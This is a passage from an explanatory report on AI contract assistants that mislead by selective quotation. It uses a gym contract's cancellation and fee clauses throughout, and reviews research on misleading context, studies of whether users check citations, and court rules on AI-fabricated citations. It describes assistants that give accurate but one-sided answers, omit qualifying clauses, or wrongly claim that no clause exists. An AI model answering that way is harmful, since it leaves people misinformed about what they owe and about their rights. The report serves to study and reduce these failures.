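The gym could reply that the length of a membership is part of the basic bargain, which courts do not normally review for fairness. Ashbourne tried this argument, and according to Henderson Chambers' *OFT v Ashbourne* (2013), a note from the chambers of the regulator's barrister, the judge agreed that the minimum period was a core term but still found it unfair in most of the contracts. The FCA's *UNFCOG 1.3 The CRA*, part of the UK financial regulator's handbook, explains that core terms are now exempt only if they are transparent and prominent. The exemption never applies to terms on a statutory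 list of potentially unfair terms. The CMA's *Unfair contract terms* (2026) links that list to disproportionate termination fees and to charges for services the business does not supply. The £600 would cover 15 months after the membership has ended.

The outcome is still uncertain because the 2011 ruling applied regulations that the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has since replaced, and because fairness depends on the circumstances of each contract. The gym's case would be stronger if the 24-month deal came with a much lower monthly fee, or if members could suspend payments when ill. Exit charges are not unlawful in themselves, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the CMA's new guidance includes an example of a termination fee that is more likely to be fair. Mondaq reports that the CMA opened an investigation into early cancellation fees in March 2026, and Travers Smith's *Consumer protection*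 names Adobe as the company concerned.

Under section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, clause 7.4 would not bind the member if it were unfair. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2015) explains that the rest of the contract would continue as far as practicable. The member could therefore probably still leave after month 9 under clause 7.1, with nothing more to pay. If a court struck out only the 24-month minimum, the 12 months in clause 1.4 would arguably apply again and the charge would be £120.

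The answer based on clause 7.1 alone may therefore come closest to the member's legal position, even though the assistant reached it by missing most of the relevant text. It would still serve the member badly, because the gym may well send a bill for £600, and the member would not know where the figure came from or that they had grounds to contest it.

### Kinds of selective quotation

The gym contract combines several problems that are easier to see separately. The examples here are invented, except the gym term about risk, which comes from the CMA's guidance.

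- An omitted exception. A travel policy covers stolen luggage, but a later clause excludes luggage left unattended. The assistant quotes only the cover.
- A special definition. The same policy pays out if a "close relative" falls ill, and its definition of the phrase leaves out grandparents.
- A prevailing document. A hotel's standard terms allow free cancellation until the day before arrival. The booking confirmation, which takes priority, makes the room non-refundable.
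- A later amendment. A lease from 2023 sets the rent at £900 a month, and the assistant quotes it correctly. In 2025 the landlord and tenant signed an amendment that raised the rent to £950.
- Words cut from a sentence. A lease provides that "the tenant may keep a pet with the landlord's written consent". The assistant quotes "the tenant may keep a pet".
- An unenforceable term quoted as if binding. A gym's terms state that members use the equipment "entirely at the member's own risk". As the CMA explains, a business generally cannot exclude liability for injuries that its own negligence causes. An injured member who sees only the quotation may never make a claim.

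A checker has to read much more text to catch some of these omissions than others. The condition about the landlord's consent is in the same sentence as the quotation, and the luggage exception is elsewhere in the same document. The rent amendment is harder to find because it was written after the 2023 lease, so the lease doesn't mention it. The law on negligence is not in the contract, so the checker has to look outside it.

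### When the answer is that no clause exists

Suppose the gym member breaks a leg and asks whether they can freeze the membership, and the assistant replies that the contract contains nothing about freezing. No single quotation can prove this, because the assistant would have to check every clause of every document that forms part of the contract. If it saw only retrieved passages, it should report only that its search found nothing. Some models in *ContractEval* often reported that no clause existed when one did, even when they were given the full contract.

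An assistant can also mislead by correctly saying that a contract has no clause on a subject, because people have legal rights that their contracts don't mention. In the Ashbourne case, the regulator argued that the contracts took away a member's right to leave if the gym seriously broke the agreement. According to CaseMine's *The Office of Fair Trading v. Ashbourne Management Services Ltd & Ors*, the judge disagreed because an average consumer would understand that they still had the right. The CMA notes that separate regulations require a cooling-off period when a consumer makes a contract online or by telephone. If an assistant tells a new member only that the contract has no clause about changing their mind, the member could lose the chance to cancel.

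For this kind of answer, a record of the documents and clauses searched and a warning that the law may give rights beyond those in the contract would be more useful than a quotation.

### How the law deals with partial quotation

Selective quotation long predates software, and the law has several responses to it. Courts interpret a clause in light of the whole contract, so a party gains little by relying on a sentence that another clause qualifies. A lawyer who advised the gym member from clause 7.1 alone would be skipping the basic step of reading it with the rest of the contract.

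The law of misrepresentation covers half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead because of what they omit. English law does not generally require a seller to volunteer information, but a seller who does speak must not tell half-truths. In *Dimmock v. Hallett* (1866), the seller of an estate described its farms as let without mentioning that the tenants had given notice to leave. The court treated this as a misrepresentation.

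Financial regulators look for the same thing in company reports. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can detect accounting fraud, draws on American enforcement cases. Its annotators marked a passage as misleading if it left out material context, even when nothing in it was false by itself. In one example, a company credits its growing revenue to customer demand and omits that the growth depended on recording sales too early.

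Consumer law also covers what a business leaves out. According to CaseMine's summary, the practices that the judge in the Ashbourne case found unfair included omitting material information. The CMA says that enforcing an unfair term is also likely to be an unfair commercial practice under a 2024 law. A gym whose chatbot quoted clause 7.4 to demand £600 would run that risk even if the quotation were exact.

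In American courts, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses partial quotation. When one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require that party to introduce any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness ought to be considered with it. Bouck (2025) gives the example of a prosecutor who introduces a defendant's admission that he owned the murder weapon. The defence can add the rest of the sentence, in which he said he had sold it months earlier.

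The rule also lets the opponent insist that the missing part come in immediately, before the partial version settles in jurors' minds. A 2023 amendment extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements (John Marshall Law School, 2023). It also stopped parties from using the hearsay rule, which restricts evidence of out-of-court statements, to keep the missing part out. Courts had disagreed on this point. According to a Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) committee paper proposing a similar change to the state's rule, some had already held that a party who quotes misleadingly loses the right to object to the rest.

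Rule 106 would be a sensible model for contract assistants because it requires only what the reader should, in fairness, see at the same time, which can include a separate statement such as the gym's order form. But the rule relies on an opponent to notice what was left out, and the gym member has no opponent to do this, so the software would have to find the missing clause itself.

### True statements that do not apply

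Clause 1.4 correctly states the minimum term in the gym's standard terms, but it does not apply to a member who signed up for 24 months. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle text that is true but does not apply to the question. One type of question asks for a state's minimum wage on a particular date, and the accompanying text gives the correct figure for a different year. The main dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to say there is not enough information.

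The researchers gave the questions to six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and looked at the questions each model had answered correctly without any text. When the models saw only the inapplicable text, they switched to the wrong answer it suggested 29.3% of the time on average. OLMo-2-13B did so 72.8% of the time, and the other five averaged about 21%. When the researchers added the passage that did apply, the average fell to 0.9%.

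This suggests that giving a contract assistant the right text would remove much of the problem. But the questions were about public facts that the models had already learned in training. No model has learned the terms of a particular person's gym membership that way, so one given only clause 1.4 would have nothing to check the 12 months against.

The inapplicable passages also stated their own date, place or subject, which should have made the mismatch easy to spot. But when Wang, Chu and colleagues asked the models directly whether each passage applied to the question, the models recognised the mismatch only 62.4% of the time. On questions where a model correctly judged the passage inapplicable, it still chose the wrong answer in a separate request 20.3% of the time.

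Telling the models to use only applicable text, and otherwise to decline to answer, roughly halved wrong answers, from 29.3% to 15.1%. This was mostly because the models declined 77.9% of the time, up from 12.2%. When the applicable passage was also present, the instruction lowered the share of correct answers from 98.8% to 93.8%. This would probably be a good trade-off for a contract assistant, because "I need to see your order form" is much more useful to the member than a confident answer of £120.

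The same experiment included false passages, which may be a better comparison for clause 1.4. The passage about the wrong year included a date that revealed the mismatch, but clause 1.4 does not mention that an order form may replace its figure. False passages misled the models 75.4% of the time when shown alone and 21.0% of the time when shown with a correct one. With both passages, the rate was 38.1% when the false one came first and 3.9% when it came second. Contracts often put standard terms before the order form, which matches the order with the higher error rate. However, the gym's clause 14.2 states which document prevails, and the models in the experiment were given no such rule.

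All six models are small by current standards, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in those that offered it. Stronger models would very likely make fewer of these mistakes.

Longer and messier text can mislead in the same way. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot*, gave models Reddit posts to help them check 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates. Some of the posts distorted the facts through framing or omission, and every system they tested did worse with retrieved posts than with none. The test was partly built to produce this result, because a post counted as misleading if it had caused GPT-4 to give the wrong verdict. Human annotators still did consistently better than the models.

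### Verdicts that model judges avoid

If assistants make these mistakes, another model could in principle catch them, but it would need a verdict for answers that are accurate but one-sided, and it would have to use it. Xu (2026) studied this in *Cherry-pick Override* with claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking collection that has such a label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The label is slightly broader than misleading by omission, because it covers claims that some of the evidence supports and some refutes.

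One of the claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models received both parts and returned only "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%. The gym problem is very similar because it also has a general rule and an exception for some people.

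Xu then gave four newer models 150 claims labeled as conflicting, along with all the evidence, so a failed search could not explain any mistakes. The instructions described the conflicting label in detail, told the models not to pick a side when the evidence conflicted, and included three worked examples. The models still picked a side on 21% to 48% of the claims. GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 29% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 30%. When the instructions only named and briefly explained the labels, all four picked a side on 59% to 64%.

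When asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, the two proprietary models often recognized the conflict. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes and quoted evidence from each side for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The other two models did not pass Xu's checks on whether the question measured recognition reliably. When there was too little evidence for any verdict, the closest case in the study to a contract with no relevant clause, the four models still picked a side between about 9% and 29% of the time, though there were only 35 such claims.

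The exact percentages deserve some caution because they depend on the collection's labels. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims for Xu, one judged three truly conflicting and the other judged two different ones truly conflicting. If people disagree this much about which qualifications matter, not applying the label will sometimes be defensible for a model. The effect of the instructions is more reliable, since the claims and labels stayed the same. Anyone who uses a model to check contract answers should give it a separate verdict for "accurate but incomplete" and explain in detail when to use it.

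### Searching for clauses that point the other way

The most direct remedy is a second search. After the assistant drafts "You can cancel at any time", the software looks for any text that would prevent or delay cancellation or impose a fee for it. In the MisleadQA results, the right passage removed nearly all the errors that inapplicable text had caused, which suggests that a second search could help a great deal if it succeeds.

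However, a model can find the contrary text and still give the wrong verdict. In another of Xu's experiments, the models first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with that list available. This corrected 24 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 44 mistakes and 20 of Claude Sonnet 5's 45. On most of the claims where these two still picked a side, they had listed evidence against that side.

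Listing both sides also created false alarms. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly reported a conflict on 20% of the claims with one-sided evidence, up from 9%. Xu also tried a separate model that could overrule the older panel if it found mixed evidence. The separate model flagged 13 of the panel's 28 mistakes, but also 21 of 100 claims with no conflict. A contract assistant with a similar rate of false alarms would attach irrelevant exceptions to many of its answers, and users might stop reading the exceptions.

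Nobody appears to have measured how well a contrary-clause search works on contracts. Its likely weak point is the wording of the query. A search for "exceptions to cancellation" might miss clause 7.4, which doesn't use words like "except" or "unless", but a search for "what happens if the member cancels early" would probably find it. Running several such queries for each answer takes little computation on a contract as short as the gym's, and the software could instead give the model the whole contract.

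### Following definitions and cross-references

Software can also attach definitions and cross-referenced clauses automatically, as the research tool STARA does. The evidence for attaching definitions is good, since Wu and Xiao's strongest model almost always applied a definition once it had one. There is less evidence for attaching cross-referenced clauses, because the tests of STARA did not measure their effect separately.

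In the gym contract, this method connects clause 7.4 to clause 1.4 but not clause 7.1 to clause 7.4. It could also miss the order form, because an exact search for the defined phrase would not match "Minimum term" with a small "t". The software would then give the £120 answer if it began at clause 7.4, and £0 if it began at clause 7.1.

The software could fix much of this by ignoring capitalization when it looks for defined terms and by attaching any clause that ranks the documents, such as clause 14.2, to every answer. It could also report broken links. With Ashbourne's current terms, for example, a program that followed the reference to the joining page would find the page missing and could ask the member for it.

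### Listing what the assistant read

An assistant could show which documents and clauses it had when it answered, such as "standard terms, all clauses; order form not supplied". This is the only one of the remedies that directly helps with claims that no clause exists. It also takes little effort and is reliable, provided the software compiles the list from its own records, because a model asked to describe what it had read could get that wrong too.

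The list shows what text the model received, but the model may not have taken all of it into account. Xu's models received all the evidence and still gave one-sided verdicts. A complete list could even make a bad answer more convincing, because a member who sees that the assistant had all 14 sections and the order form will reasonably assume it used them. The list is most useful when it shows that text was missing, and no study in this area seems to have tested whether such a list leads to better answers.

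### Scoring against an expert's full set of clauses

A developer could also have lawyers mark every clause that bears on a question, and then measure how many of them the assistant cites:

```
completeness = needed clauses that the answer cites / all needed clauses
```

For the member's question, a lawyer might list clauses 7.1, 7.4 and 14.2 and the order form as relevant. The answer that cites only clause 7.1 scores 1 out of 4, the £120 answer scores 2 and the £600 answer scores 4. This ranks the three answers sensibly, whereas the answer citing only clause 7.1 got full marks on the usual citation scores.

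*What's Left Unsaid* (2026) tests whether models can detect news previews that mislead by leaving out context, using the full article as the reference. To make the test demanding, it discards previews that only announce simple facts such as dates and places. A contract version would have to keep statements of simple facts, since a date or a number of months can decide how much somebody owes. The nearest equivalent for contracts is the checklist Shin used for contract reviews, on which even Claude Opus 5.5 covered less than half of the points.

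This kind of scoring is expensive because it takes lawyers' time. It can only test an assistant in advance, since no expert set exists when a member asks a new question about their own contract. Lawyers will also disagree about what belongs in the set. One might include clause 1.4 because the member may come across it and wonder why the answer isn't 12 months, while another would leave it out because the order form overrides it. A simple count also gives every omission the same weight, although leaving out clause 14.2 when the answer already gives the 24 months does far less harm than leaving out the order form. Weighting each clause by how much its absence changes the answer would be fairer, but it would take even more of the lawyers' time.

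The set should also include the relevant law. If the lawyers mark only passages in the contract, the £600 answer gets a perfect score, and an assistant tuned to that score would learn to tell members they owe money that a court would probably not make them pay.

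## Do readers check citations, and do citations change their trust?

Most remedies for selective quotation show readers more material, such as a contrary clause or a list of the documents searched, which helps only those who look at it. When researchers have recorded what people do with AI answers, people have usually left most sources unopened, and citations have tended to raise their trust anyway.

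Citations can also protect readers who never open them, if software uses them to reject bad answers, as Guan's news summariser does. But asking a model for citations does not by itself make it careful, as *Cited but Unused* showed with small models.

### How often people open a source

The best evidence on everyday behaviour comes from a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that cites sources, and people almost never clicked those sources. They clicked ordinary search results on 8% of visits when a summary was present, compared with 15% when there was none. The study may slightly undercount clicks on cited sources because it matched only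 the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries in April, after the searches.

People check citations more in experiments, probably because they know that somebody wants their judgement. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. *Is That Clear?* (2026) tested whether people treat an answer differently when the assistant has asked them clarifying questions.

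In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each saw eight factual claims with an AI verdict and could open two evidence documents without leaving the page.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
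| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | At most about 12%, for ChatGPT |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking a link | 26% of answers with links |
| *Is That Clear?* | Opening a source | 46% of answers, or 37% after clarifying questions |
| Warren and colleagues | Opening both documents for every claim | 64% of people |

Readers vary widely around the averages. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance.

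The last row is encouraging for contract assistants, which can easily show a clause next to the answer. But Warren and colleagues did not compare their design with ordinary links, and their participants had been given a fact-checking task, so convenience may explain only part of the difference. A written explanation also reduced checking. About 83% of the people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also read an explanation. A contract assistant's plain-English summary could easily have the same effect.

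The result for clarifying questions is also relevant, because an assistant that lacks the order form should ask for it. The gap between 46% and 37% could be chance, but people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. A gym member who has just uploaded an order form may well assume that the assistant used it properly.

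People also check less when they like the answer. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people, mostly researchers and industry experts, use Google and one of three AI search engines while thinking aloud. On debate topics, they clicked an average of 0.48 sources when the question leaned towards their own opinion and 1.72 when it leaned the other way. Similarly, a gym member who wants to leave has little reason to check the clause after reading that they can cancel at any time.

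The same participants clicked about one source per question in the AI search engines and about four in Google, partly because the AI engines listed only about four sources each time. One participant said of citations, "I don't verify it." But 19 of the 21 complained that the AI engines selected information to suit the question, and some noticed this when they opened a source and found both sides of the argument. Opening the whole document can therefore expose selective quotation, at least when a researcher has asked an expert to look closely.

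### What citations do to trust

Ding and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which each answer had zero, one or five citations. The citations were either relevant web pages or pages taken at random from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Citations raised trust, and five raised it no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did.

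The finding about random citations is weaker than it sounds. Hovering over a citation showed only a web address, so most participants did not know where the random ones led. Among people who checked the random citations, average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. People who checked any citation tended to trust the answer less, but we cannot tell from the trial whether checking lowered their trust or whether doubtful people were more likely to check.

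Trust is only a problem if it leads people to accept wrong answers, which Kim and colleagues measured directly. Without links or an explanation, participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers. Adding links lowered this to 68.2% but raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, links helped less, lowering agreement from 82.8% to 76.9%.

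When people received a wrong answer with links, those who clicked still ended up wrong most of the time, but they reached the right answer more often than those who didn't click (37.0% compared with 24.2%). They also took about twice as long over the questions. People chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

A more serious difficulty in applying this result to contracts is that the experiment's links led to accurate pages, which often contradicted the wrong answer. The gym assistant's citation leads to clause 7.1, which agrees with its wrong answer. A reader who checks the quotation will find it accurate and may well become more confident in that answer.

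### A quotation beside the claim

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing readers who see a quotation with readers who see the whole document. The researchers asked 162 American adults to judge AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third read an explanation by an AI model told to justify the answer.

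| What people could open | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | About 26% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | About 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | About 60% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures and the overall share of answers each group accepted. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the explanations clearly made people miss errors. Paragraphs cut the time by more than a quarter and seem to have made people warier. By the same calculation, people shown paragraphs rejected about 16% of the correct answers, against 9% for people with the full article.

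This supports showing the contract's own words instead of an AI model's explanation of why they support the answer. It does not show that people would read those words, because Irons and colleagues left out participants who seldom opened the material. The advantage of paragraphs may also shrink on harder questions. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article did somewhat better than people with paragraphs, though this difference too could be due to chance. The gym member's question is one of these harder ones, because its answer is spread over several clauses.

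Other experiments favour visible evidence. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems, and highlighting the relevant facts cut their time by nearly 25%. That average covers both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the students caught more mistakes. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window with the steps and results behind a claim about data. People rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate. For incorrect claims, the window also worked better than showing the computer code, probably because it was easier to read.

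### What lawyers say, and what is known about what they do

Lawyers describe much more thorough checking. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) includes interviews with four lawyers about how they review another lawyer's work. One compares each sentence with the relevant part of the contract. Another counts the exceptions to check that the answer has as many as the contract. A third searches the contract for related keywords and then scrolls through all of it, which would very probably turn up the gym's clause 7.4.

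These accounts describe good practice, but nobody observed the lawyers following it. The lawyers who filed invented citations had plainly not checked them. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. Finding invented citations may have led them to check more, or they may have found them because they already checked more often.

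*ContraVis* (2026) tested a tool that shows conflicting contract passages side by side. Three legal experts found it useful for confirming contradictions, but only one agreed they would use it in their own work. They also wanted it to separate real contradictions from ordinary exceptions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) analyses legal duties about relying on legal AI and argues that no body of evidence yet supports them. None of these studies recorded how often lawyers open a cited clause, or what they miss when they do.

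### How rarely people read contracts

Consumers read contracts even less than they read sources. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. An earlier version of the study (2009) counted anyone who had the agreement open for even one second, and found that people ignored it however easy it was to reach.

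They concluded that the effort of reading and understanding the text is a bigger obstacle than the effort of finding it. This is a fair argument for clause citations, which reduce the reading to a sentence or two. The shoppers also had no dispute to settle, whereas someone who asks an assistant about cancelling has a reason to care about the answer.

The study tested the "informed minority" theory, which holds that a few careful buyers can protect everyone, because a seller who can't tell them apart has to offer good terms to all. Citations might work the same way if a few careful users complain and the supplier fixes its assistant. For software licences, the 2009 version estimated that losing every buyer who read the terms would cost a seller less than adding one generous term, free support. Citation checkers are a much larger minority, at least in experiments, so they may have more influence.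 But they can complain only about mistakes they notice. They can easily report a quotation that isn't in the contract, but they may not notice that the assistant left out clause 7.4 until the gym bills them.

### When the quoted term is not binding

Many contracts contain unenforceable terms. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes a study of 70 Massachusetts leases in which 51 had at least one. Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021) reports on a study of 170,000 Philadelphia leases from 2005 to 2019, which found that leases had tilted further towards landlords over time, largely because more landlords were using shared forms.

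In *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, Furth-Matzkin (2019) asked Massachusetts tenants to imagine renting a flat in Boston, gave them a lease to read and sign, and then described a problem with the tenancy. Tenants whose lease contained an unenforceable term were about eight times as likely to bear a cost that the law puts on the landlord as those whose lease stated an enforceable one. They also did worse than those whose lease did not mention the matter.

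In a second experiment, an unenforceable term made tenants less likely to search online for their rights, and it distorted their view of the law even when they did search. The tenants' choices were hypothetical, though, and people facing a real bill might search harder. Across four studies, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019, *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*) found that fine print can discourage people who discover that a seller deceived them, even if they did not read it when they signed.

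A contract assistant that quotes an unenforceable term could make this worse. Most people never read their contract, so a bad clause has no effect until a dispute makes them look for it. The assistant then finds the clause for them and presents it as the answer. If the gym member checks the quotation of clause 7.4, they will find that it matches the contract, and the question of the £600 will seem settled. A citation may also discourage further questions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to a wrong answer without an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 47.1%.

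In Furth-Matzkin's third experiment, accurate information about tenants' rights greatly reduced the harm, although she warns that people may take in less of it in real life. An assistant could therefore put a short note on the law next to the quoted clause.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested clause citations on people asking about a consumer contract. A useful trial would give each participant a contract, a question and an AI answer, then measure what they decided to do and how much they expected to pay. Participants would need a reward for being right, to stand in for the money at stake in a real dispute.

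The answers should include four kinds: one that is correct and complete, one that the cited clause does not support, one that leaves out a qualifying clause, and one that quotes an unenforceable term as if it were binding. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four displays:

- no citation;
- a link to the clause;
- the clause quoted beside the claim;
- the quotation together with any qualifying clause and a note on the law.

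About 300 people per display would usually be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who reject a misleading answer. The software should log every clause each participant opens and for how long, and the researchers should ask participants afterwards what they checked and compare their answers with the log. A separate group of lawyers should do the same tasks. If the results were promising, a company could repeat the comparison of displays with its own customers, who would be asking about contracts they had signed.

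The most important answers to test are those that leave out a relevant clause, such as "you can cancel at any time". A quotation beside the claim will probably help people reject answers that the contract does not support, but it could also make them more willing to accept answers that leave something out. Only a trial that scores the two kinds of answer separately would show this.

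## Which laws and court rules already demand sources or penalise wrong advice?

Readers seldom open citations, so it matters whether the law holds anyone else responsible for mistakes. American courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible, and several tightened that duty in 2026. Consumers who get bad advice from a chatbot rely on more general law, such as negligence and advertising rules. None of the rules described here requires an assistant to cite the clause behind its answer, although a 2020 New York rule comes fairly close for lawyers' court papers.

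### Rule 11 and the judges' own orders

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs filings in civil cases in American federal trial courts. Anyone who presents a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidentiary support and that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule long predates ChatGPT and also applies to people without lawyers.

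The rule's wording covers the claims in a filing, not the citations, so a lawyer who states the law correctly but cites an invented case could try to argue that the claim itself was sound. Some judges have closed that gap by explaining how they read the rule. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), from the Chambers of Magistrate Judge Jason A. Robertson, states that people filing in a federal court in Oklahoma also certify that the authorities they cite exist and "are accurately represented". A person must verify each authority, and admitting to using AI neither excuses an error nor reduces the penalty.

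Other judges have issued orders specifically about AI. Oliver Roberts counted at least 300 of them in National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). One of the earliest, from Judge Brantley Starr in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that they had checked its output against a traditional legal database. Ryan Walter describes more recent examples in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026). The federal trial courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose their use of AI and certify that they have verified the results, and one judge in Illinois prohibits using AI to draft memoranda.

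Roberts and Walter both argue that such orders merely repeat Rule 11 and that they have failed, because the number of fake citations kept rising after judges introduced them. The orders do largely repeat Rule 11. It is harder to establish that they failed, since AI use was also growing and nobody knows how many fake citations there would have been without them. Charlotin's quarterly counts have also fallen during 2026.

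### The rules of 2026

In *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida required everyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, to represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The requirement took effect on 15 June. A court can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to respond. A companion order prohibits Florida's other courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, which had differed between circuits.

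The new representation is stricter than an older one beside it, in which signers vouch for a document's "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief. The sentence about authorities has no such qualification, so a lawyer who honestly believed that an invented case was real has still made a false representation, though the court may decide not to punish it. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a lawyer who gives the right name, volume and page but misdescribes the decision. Robertson's "accurately represented" covers that mistake more plainly.

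New York took a lighter approach. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) set a policy, in force since 1 June, that lawyers and parties may use AI for court papers and should not have to disclose it. The order leaves any new certification to individual courts, which may adopt a model rule requiring the signer to certify that they have reviewed the paper and that it contains no fabricated "cases, statutes, or other material".

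Connecticut's judges followed in June. Lawyers and people representing themselves must independently verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, or risk losing the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. On 20 November the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, posted a rule that also covers quotations. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that filers will have to certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to a violation by disregarding the affected issue, striking the document or dismissing the appeal. A committee that advises Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is considering a similar requirement, according to Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers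 to verify AI citations* (2026).

Most of these rules were written in response to invented precedents, so their wording does not always fit contracts. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because no court appears to have ruled on the question.

| Rule | What the filer answers for | Would it cover a brief that quotes an invented contract clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Evidence for factual claims, a basis in law for legal ones | Yes, as a factual claim without evidence |
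| Florida Rule 2.515 | Legal authorities that exist and are accurately cited | Only under the older "good grounds" representation |
| New York model rule | No fabricated cases, statutes or other material | Probably, as "other material" |
| Connecticut | Independent checks of AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence | Probably |
| Tenth Circuit | Human checks of authorities and quotations | Probably, as a quotation |

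By the same reasoning, Florida's new sentence would not have covered the invented witnesses in *Sandoval*, because they were not legal authorities, but New York's model rule probably would have.

A lawyer could quote the gym's clause 7.1 to a court, leave out clause 7.4, and still truthfully certify that the quotation was real and that a person had checked it. Rule 11 deals better with this kind of selective quotation because it covers the argument. A lawyer who argues that the member can leave free of charge needs some basis for that in the contract as a whole or in the law. Florida and New York keep similar general duties alongside their new wording.

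Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, calls the new rules unnecessary because lawyers already had to read their sources before signing. She considers fake citations a problem of competence, not technology. This is fair for lawyers, but most people in the American part of Charlotin's database had no lawyer. Someone who has never filed a document before may not know that they have to check a brief's citations, and a plainly worded rule could help them. Florida's rule also replaced a patchwork of local requirements, which is useful even if the duty is old.

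### Links to every authority, or copies of them

A certification depends on the honesty and care of the person who signs it. Roberts and Walter each propose something a court could verify when it receives the document.

Roberts's "Hyperlink Rule" would require each decision, statute or other authority in an electronic filing to have a working link to an official government source or a widely used legal database. His draft exempts people without lawyers unless the court orders otherwise. It also lets a lawyer certify that the authority is not available online, that the filing system can't handle links, or that adding them would be an undue burden. Roberts argues that a lawyer who looks for a link to an invented case will find none and discover the mistake before the judge does.

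He acknowledges that under his rule, lawyers could still misdescribe real authorities "or selectively quote precedent", as they did long before AI. A similar rule for contracts would have the same limit, since advice could link to a real clause, such as 7.1, and still misdescribe it.

Walter proposes that lawyers file an "authentication folder" containing a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would check the citations against the folder and reject any document that cited a case without a copy. Lawyers would not need an expensive research subscription, and they could save each case as they read it. Walter accepts that this would take lawyers more time and make court records larger, but he thinks the burden is modest because lawyers have to check their citations anyway.

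The lawyers in *Mata* filed copies of invented decisions that ChatGPT had written, which contradicts his further claim that an invented case could never pass because it has no text to file. To catch such copies, the filing system would have to compare them with a reliable collection of decisions, and a court with that collection would hardly need copies from the lawyers.

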